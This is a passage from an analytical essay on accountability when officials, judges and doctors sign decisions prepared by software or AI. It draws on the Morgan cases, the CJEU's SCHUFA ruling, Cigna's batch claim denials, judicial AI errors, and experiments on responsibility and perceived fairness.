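In 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture set maximum rates for agencies that sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The law required a "full hearing" first. An examiner took the testimony and an assistant secretary heard the oral argument, but the Secretary signed the order. The agencies alleged that he had read none of the evidence and knew the case only from talking to his staff.

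In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Secretary of Agriculture had to consider and appraise the evidence himself, though assistants could investigate and subordinates could sift and analyse the testimony. "The one who decides must hear," wrote Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes. The Court rejected the government's argument that courts should presume officials to be conscientious, and that it was enough for them to take full legal responsibility for their decisions. People who rely on sign-off today make much the same argument. The Secretary's order mentioned "careful consideration of the entire record", but Hughes would not treat those words as proof, because officials could then avoid the requirement just by saying they had met it.

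Hughes also noticed that the assistant secretary had heard the argument but took no responsibility for the order, while the Secretary took responsibility but, according to the agencies, had heard nothing. If the assistant secretary had made the order himself, the only question would have been whether the Secretary could delegate the whole task to him. An office cannot solve the problem by delegating the whole task to an AI assistant, because the assistant cannot take responsibility, so whoever signs its work also has to consider the evidence.

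The agencies' case returned to the U.S. Supreme Court in 1938 as *Morgan v. United States*. By then it had emerged that the Secretary had only sampled the testimony. Counsel argued that subordinates who sift evidence may not choose between competing inferences, which is close to the line Quebec's chief judges now draw for AI. The Court struck down the order on a different ground, that subordinates had prepared the findings and the agencies had never had a chance to see and answer them.

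In 1941 the same dispute produced a rule that protects officials from questions about how they reached a decision. A lower court had let the agencies question the Secretary at length about how he studied the record and consulted his staff. The U.S. Supreme Court held that he should never have faced those questions, because questioning a judge this way would be "destructive of judicial responsibility" and officials who do similar work deserve the same respect. A 1971 ruling, *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe*, allowed such questions where there is a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour.

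American officials who hold this kind of hearing must therefore consider the evidence, but the people affected can seldom find out whether they did. There is good reason to protect officials from questioning, since few could do their jobs if every losing party could cross-examine them. The protection was also easier to tolerate when the assistants were human, because even if the Secretary read nothing, the examiner and the assistant secretary had listened to the case. An official who signs an AI draft without reading it may be approving a decision that no person has considered.

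British law allows more delegation within a ministry. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a company challenged the wartime requisition of its food factory because an official, not the minister, had made the decision. The Court of Appeal held that this was lawful. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have far too many functions to perform them all in person, so an official's decision is legally the minister's own. The minister answers to Parliament for that decision, and would also have to answer for giving an important matter to someone too junior.

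The Carltona principle has limits. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that the law had required the Secretary of State to personally consider whether to detain the Irish politician Gerry Adams in 1973. Because a junior minister had made the detention order, the detention was unlawful, and the court quashed his convictions for trying to escape.

It is doubtful whether the principle covers software. Lord Greene assumed that a responsible official had made the decision, and Parliament has passed specific laws where it wanted computers to decide. The Social Security Act 1998, for example, lets a computer make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation. A caseworker who decides the lawyer's claim acts in the Home Secretary's name. If the caseworker merely approves an AI system's text, a minister still answers in Parliament, but perhaps nobody can tell the tribunal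 why the disabled brakes did not matter.

### When a score counts as the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has considered a case in which one company prepared a decision and another made it. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA gave OQ her score and a broad description of its methods. It would not say which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It added that lenders, not SCHUFA, decided whom to lend to.

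Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the applicant's score was too low.

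The judges worried that treating a score as only a preparatory step would leave a gap in the law, because OQ could not have got an explanation of the score from either SCHUFA or the bank. SCHUFA would not have had to explain it, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything. The bank would have made the decision but could not have explained the score, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

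Under the ruling, an agency may produce a score of this kind only if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The safeguards include the person's right to have a human intervene, to express a view and to contest the decision.

The SCHUFA ruling gives legal force to part of the argument that preparing a decision already shapes it. But whether a score counts as a decision depends on how much the lender relies on it, so the same score could be a decision at one bank and only one consideration at another. The legal site Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score in SCHUFA counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behave.

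German courts have disagreed about who has to prove whether a SCHUFA score determined a lender's refusal. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, a regional court in Bayreuth presumed that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA could show otherwise, and awarded the claimant €3,000. A court in Bamberg reached a similar conclusion and awarded €1,000. Higher regional courts in Nuremberg and Munich have instead required specific evidence that the score determined the refusal. An applicant will find that hard to supply, because only the lender knows how it weighed the score. SCHUFA said it would appeal the rulings it had lost.

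The Wiesbaden court that had asked for the CJEU's opinion later ruled that SCHUFA must explain its scoring (PPC Land, *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*). The court relied on a February 2025 CJEU decision about people's right to information about automated decisions.

Regulators have applied the ruling too. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes an Austrian consumer who applied online to an energy supplier and received a confirmation, then a rejection about a minute later. The regulator found no human involvement and barred the credit agency KSV1870 from scoring this person for automated decisions without consent. It let the energy supplier keep its automated screening, which it accepted as necessary for entering into contracts, but reprimanded the supplier for failing to inform customers properly. In Hamburg,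 the regulator fined a financial company €492,000 because it had rejected credit card applications automatically and answered applicants' questions with boilerplate.

A process can fall under Article 22 even if a person takes part in it. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, concludes from court and regulatory decisions that human review is not enough to take a process outside the article if the reviewer has no criteria for interpreting the output or no authority to depart from it. Mike also argues that several automated steps can together amount to an automated decision. This could matter in an asylum office that used AI to find country reports, summarise the interview, list contradictions and draft the refusal, even if no single step settled the claim.

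*Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023), a statement from Hamburg's data protection authority, likewise treats the ruling as important for AI-based decisions far beyond credit. But none of these rulings concerns a summary. Unlike a low credit score, a fair summary of the lawyer's interview doesn't recommend a decision. A list of her contradictions with a risk rating at the top would be much closer to a score.

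British courts do not have to follow SCHUFA, which the CJEU decided after Britain left the EU. Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", so British courts will also have to decide how much involvement is enough.

How often people follow a score is useful evidence of how much they rely on it, but they might have made the same decisions without it. For example, a loan officer who can see an applicant's unpaid debts might refuse the loan without seeing the score. A regulator could test reliance by giving loan officers files that differ only in the score. If their decisions changed with the score, that would be better evidence of reliance than how often they agreed with it.

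### Signatures with little behind them

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, a March 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software checked each treatment against a list of those Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors then signed the denials in batches. Many states require a doctor's review before an insurer rejects a claim on medical grounds.

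Reviewing 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. At five minutes each, it would have taken 25,000 hours, the work of about 78 doctors employed full time for the two months. Cigna must have known from its staffing alone that the doctors were not reading patients' files.

Cigna disputed the criticism, saying that the software was simple sorting technology, not AI, that it helped pay doctors faster, and that it applied to relatively inexpensive procedures that patients had already received. Many of the denials may have been correct. But a doctor who spent one second on a claim could explain how the software worked but not whether this patient had needed the test. Patients could appeal, but Cigna had estimated that only 5% would. In 2023 patients sued the company, which had designed the process and could change it more easily than any individual doctor could.

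California has since passed the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025. When insurers use AI to review claims, the Act requires a qualified professional to make any denial on medical grounds and to consider the patient's own circumstances. Such a law requires real consideration of each case, as *Morgan* did in 1936, but it will achieve little if nobody checks how long the professional takes.

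Two American federal judges issued defective orders in July 2025. In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals withdrew an opinion in a securities case after a lawyer pointed out false quotations and misdescribed rulings. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate replaced an order that had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes. The state's lawyers had noticed that the order named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law.

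Wingate at first declined to explain the errors to the state's lawyers. Both judges explained them that October, after Senator Grassley had written to them. Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for research, against his chambers' policy. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help prepare a draft. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual review, and they described new safeguards. Wingate, for example, now has a second clerk review each draft and attach printed copies of the cases it cites.

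Parts of the system worked, since lawyers caught the errors quickly and the judges corrected the orders, but it took a senator to get a full explanation. The consequences were mostly bad publicity and new procedures, which is perhaps reasonable for a first mistake. According to the explanations, the errors began with the most junior people involved, although the judges were responsible for the review that had not happened. A lack of training may be part of the problem. PYMNTS's *Study Finds 60% of Federal Judges Incorporate AI in Court Work* (2026) reports that more than 45% of the judges in the Northwestern survey had received no AI training from their court's administration.

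Flaws in a public court order are much easier to catch than flaws in an asylum refusal, because the order goes to lawyers on both sides, one of whom usually wants to find something wrong with it. An asylum refusal goes to one applicant, who may have no lawyer and may not know that the caseworker read only a summary.

Public pressure may not fill that gap. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants judged the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. The decisions came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but kept the final say. Participants considered the algorithm alone less fair than the human. Giving a human the final say eliminated that difference, even when the human scrutinised the recommendation only minimally.

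NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* outlines an earlier version of the research, which compared thorough with brief review. In the new experiments, the amount of scrutiny made little difference to whether human involvement restored perceived fairness. Human involvement restored it fully among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed automated process look legitimate.

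The participants judged other people's cases, and someone facing prison might care much more about whether the judge had read the file. Still, the results are a reason not to measure oversight by public trust, because an office that added a one-second human check could end most complaints about automation without preventing any errors.

### Blame and control

In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduces her title term, "moral crumple zone", for the person who absorbs blame for an automated system. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when a complex system fails, blame often falls on the nearest human operator, who had limited control over it, and this protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

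A fatal crash in Arizona both supports the argument and complicates it. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road. Investigators found that the software had failed to identify her correctly and that Uber had poor safety procedures. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. However, investigators also found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone for much of the trip. Vasquez had less control than the driver of an ordinary car, but still enough to affect the outcome.

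An asylum office could apply the same thinking to its own errors. If the caseworker refuses the lawyer's claim because a summary left out the disabled brakes, who should answer for the refusal depends on why nobody caught the omission.

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The tool often drops details from the middle of long interviews | The developer, and the officials who tested and bought the tool |
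| The office stopped checking summaries before caseworkers saw them | The senior officials who made that choice |
| Managers left 15 minutes to review a 50-page transcript | The managers who set the quota |
| The caseworker had enough time but did not open the transcript | The caseworker |

Blaming the caseworker alone makes sense only in the last row. In the other rows, warning or dismissing the caseworker would leave the cause in place, and the next caseworker would make the same mistake.

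Defenders of strict personal responsibility reply that dividing the blame gives everyone an excuse. Caseworkers who know they will answer for every error have a strong reason to open the transcript, refuse an impossible quota or report a bad tool. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) provides some evidence for this. Participants did a simulated flight task with an imperfect automated aid, and those who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of the errors that come from relying on automation.

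A recent experiment with doctors was less encouraging. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) randomly assigned 105 licensed doctors in China to four groups and analysed results from the 96 who passed attention checks. Each doctor diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2, and could change their diagnosis if it differed from the AI's. One group read that doctors bore full responsibility, and another read that doctors and the AI's developers shared it equally. A third group received reminders of responsibility when doctor and AI disagreed, and a control group received no such instructions.

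| | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 59.2% | 15.0 points |
| Doctor fully responsible | 59.6% | 19.3 points |
| Responsibility shared equally | 49.6% | 38.3 points |
| Reminders at disagreements | 71.7% | 4.0 points |

Full responsibility made no detectable difference to accuracy, but with 24 doctors per group, the experiment could have failed to clearly show a nine-point change in either direction. Equal responsibility may have lowered accuracy, though chance could also explain that result. Equal responsibility clearly worsened how well doctors' confidence matched their results. Doctors who received reminders at disagreements did clearly better than the control group on both measures.

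The result supports the view that reminding people to think at the right moment works better than telling them beforehand that they will take the blame. It is weaker evidence about real liability, because nobody in an online exercise can lose a licence or face a lawsuit. Liu and Wu also did not deliberately put errors in the advice or report how often GPT-5.2 was right, so the reminders may have helped doctors accept good advice more than reject bad advice.

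The four-point gap is also surprisingly small. A doctor who was 72% sure of each of ten answers, and whose confidence was exactly right, would show an average gap of about 11 points by chance. Another team should repeat the experiment before hospitals redesign their software around it.

Such reminders also work only when the person and the AI visibly disagree. When a doctor and the AI made the same diagnosis, the experiment moved straight to the next case, even if both were wrong. A reminder wouldn't help a caseworker whose summary left out the brakes, because the caseworker would see nothing to disagree with.

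### Who pays when medical AI is wrong

Medical law still places most of the liability on doctors and hospitals. In the United States, a patient who sues for malpractice has to show that the doctor provided worse care than a reasonably competent doctor would have. Following an AI system's advice is not an automatic defence. A hospital may also be liable for choosing, installing or supervising a system carelessly. Suing the developer is harder, partly because courts have often treated software differently from physical products and because a doctor usually stands between the product and the patient. American courts have decided few cases about modern AI, so it is uncertain how they will divide responsibility.

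Liu and Wu note that current arrangements often place the main burden on the individual clinician, which may lead doctors to practise defensively. Defensive doctors do not necessarily check AI more carefully. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) found that mock jurors were more likely to side with a patient whose radiologist had missed an abnormality if an AI system had flagged it. A radiologist who expects this may find it safer to follow the AI's warnings, including false ones, and order tests that patients don't need.

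The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 will make it easier to sue the developers of software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the link. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability, so claims against careless users of AI will still depend mainly on national law.

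### Telling people what the AI did

People can't question an AI system's contribution if they don't know about it. The 1938 *Morgan* ruling is a good precedent for disclosure. The livestock agencies in that case lost their chance to answer the findings because nobody showed them the subordinates' work. The barristers who advised the Open Rights Group reached a similar conclusion about asylum applicants and their interview summaries.

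A notice that says only "we used AI in this decision" would help little. The lawyer from country B needs to see the summary itself and know what the caseworker read. Given the results of Chen and colleagues, an office should be especially careful with the sentence "a human reviewed this decision", because it may reassure her whether or not the review was any good. "The caseworker read the full transcript before seeing the summary" would be more useful, and easier to expose if false.

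Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in certain decisions. Article 50 requires those who publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest to disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Lawyers may disagree about whether Article 50 covers court judgments. If it does, a judge's sign-off could remove the duty to tell readers that AI wrote the judgment, even though readers would then have more reason to ask how thoroughly the judge reviewed it.

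Disclosure has costs. Some applicants will challenge harmless uses of AI, and officials may stop using a helpful tool to avoid the argument.

### Why a well-written explanation is weaker evidence now

Writing reasons makes officials think, so a good letter used to be some evidence that the official had thought about the case. Few people could write a convincing refusal of the lawyer's claim without reading her interview, but an AI assistant can write one in seconds for a caseworker who has not opened the file.

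The formula that measured the value of a contradiction in the lawyer's story can also measure the value of a good letter:

odds of real consideration after reading the letter = odds before × (share of considered claims with a good letter ÷ share of unconsidered claims with one)

Suppose that before a tribunal reads the letter, it thinks there is a 50% chance that the caseworker considered the evidence. This figure is invented.

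| | Caseworker writes alone | AI drafts the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Good letter if the caseworker considered the evidence | 90% | 95% |
| Good letter if the caseworker did not | 30% | 90% |
| Chance of real consideration, given a good letter | 75% | 51% |

AI increases the share of letters that are good, but a good letter is then almost no evidence that anyone considered the claim. The applicant still benefits from a clear letter, because she can see which arguments to attack. But the tribunal needs other evidence that the caseworker thought about the claim.

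AI-drafted reasons could also make weak decisions more acceptable. Henning and Langenbach report in *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap* that giving reasons makes public decision-making seem fairer. If that holds for reasons that nobody thought through, an office could gain trust through better-written explanations even if its decisions did not improve.

A stronger duty to give reasons should therefore require more than longer letters, which AI can easily write. An office could have the caseworker write down the decisive facts and the best point in the applicant's favour before asking the assistant for a draft. A supervisor could also pick a few decisions each month and ask the caseworker to explain them without the assistant. The 1941 *Morgan* decision limits what American courts may ask an official, but it does not stop a department from questioning its own staff.

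Judges could face a similar test. In *AI-Judicial Simulation*, Akdemir, Lim and colleagues examine an arrangement in which AI helps write judicial opinions while the judge keeps "ultimate epistemic control" and responsibility. One practical definition of that control is the ability to defend each important step of the opinion to a colleague and say what evidence would have changed the result. A judge who could do this would be accountable for an AI-drafted opinion in a way that Cigna's doctors were not accountable for their denials.

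### Records of each step

A log could show things a letter cannot, such as which documents the caseworker opened, what they asked the assistant, what it returned, and how the final decision differed from the draft. If the lawyer appealed, the tribunal could see whether the assistant's summary omitted the brakes or the caseworker overlooked them. This would help with the problem of many hands, because the tribunal would know whose contribution to examine. A log could also reveal approval without real review, since times in Cigna's own records made it possible to calculate the 1.2 seconds.

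*To boldly go where AI must not go alone* proposes building such records into the work. Its design requires people to complete certain stages, however capable the AI is, and records each step. It was made for researchers who classify text, and its human stages include refining the categories and confirming interpretations in discussion. The record has the considerable advantage of not depending on the AI to describe its own reasoning truthfully. An asylum office could similarly prevent its software from issuing a decision until the caseworker had recorded the main facts and the applicant's answers to any doubts.

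But caseworkers who are short of time may paste the same sentence into every file. Detailed logs can also make staff feel watched and discourage them from asking the assistant naive questions or testing ideas they may later reject.

American courts would have to decide how the 1941 rule applies to logs. A log showing whether an official opened the record would reveal much less about the official's thinking than an hour of cross-examination, so courts could reasonably allow such logs while still restricting cross-examination. Full transcripts of a judge's conversations with an assistant would be closer to private deliberations. A court could keep them sealed unless other evidence suggested the judge had not considered the case.

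### Caseloads and developers

No record or reminder will help if officials have too little time to check. At the average speeds in the Home Office pilot, a caseworker with five hours a day for this work could review four transcripts without AI summaries or six with them. If managers raise the quota from four to six as soon as the tool arrives, the caseworker will have no time for a full review when something looks wrong.

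A limit on caseload would prevent this if the office based it on how long a real check takes. Because a simple claim may take an hour and a complicated one several days, the office could set a minimum time for each type of claim, rather than one limit for everyone, and investigate decisions made in much less time. The limit would cost money, and applicants would wait longer unless the office hired more staff. But an office that cannot afford the limit should count fewer of its decisions as human-reviewed.

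Making developers liable would place some of the cost of errors on the companies that can fix them for every user at once. A developer who learns that its tool neglects the middle of long interviews can improve every summary, instead of leaving caseworkers to correct them one at a time. Developers would also have a reason to publish error rates and warn customers about unsuitable uses. But offices might check less if someone else would pay, so a developer's liability for a badly designed tool should not excuse an office that never tested it.

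The EU's new directive would do little for the lawyer from country B even if she had applied in an EU country. It provides compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a wrongful refusal in itself. A ministry could partly fill the gap with a contract that requires the developer to report known failures, open its test results to auditors and pay to reopen affected claims. The ministry would still have to answer to the tribunal, because the ministry chose the tool and only the ministry can grant her protection.
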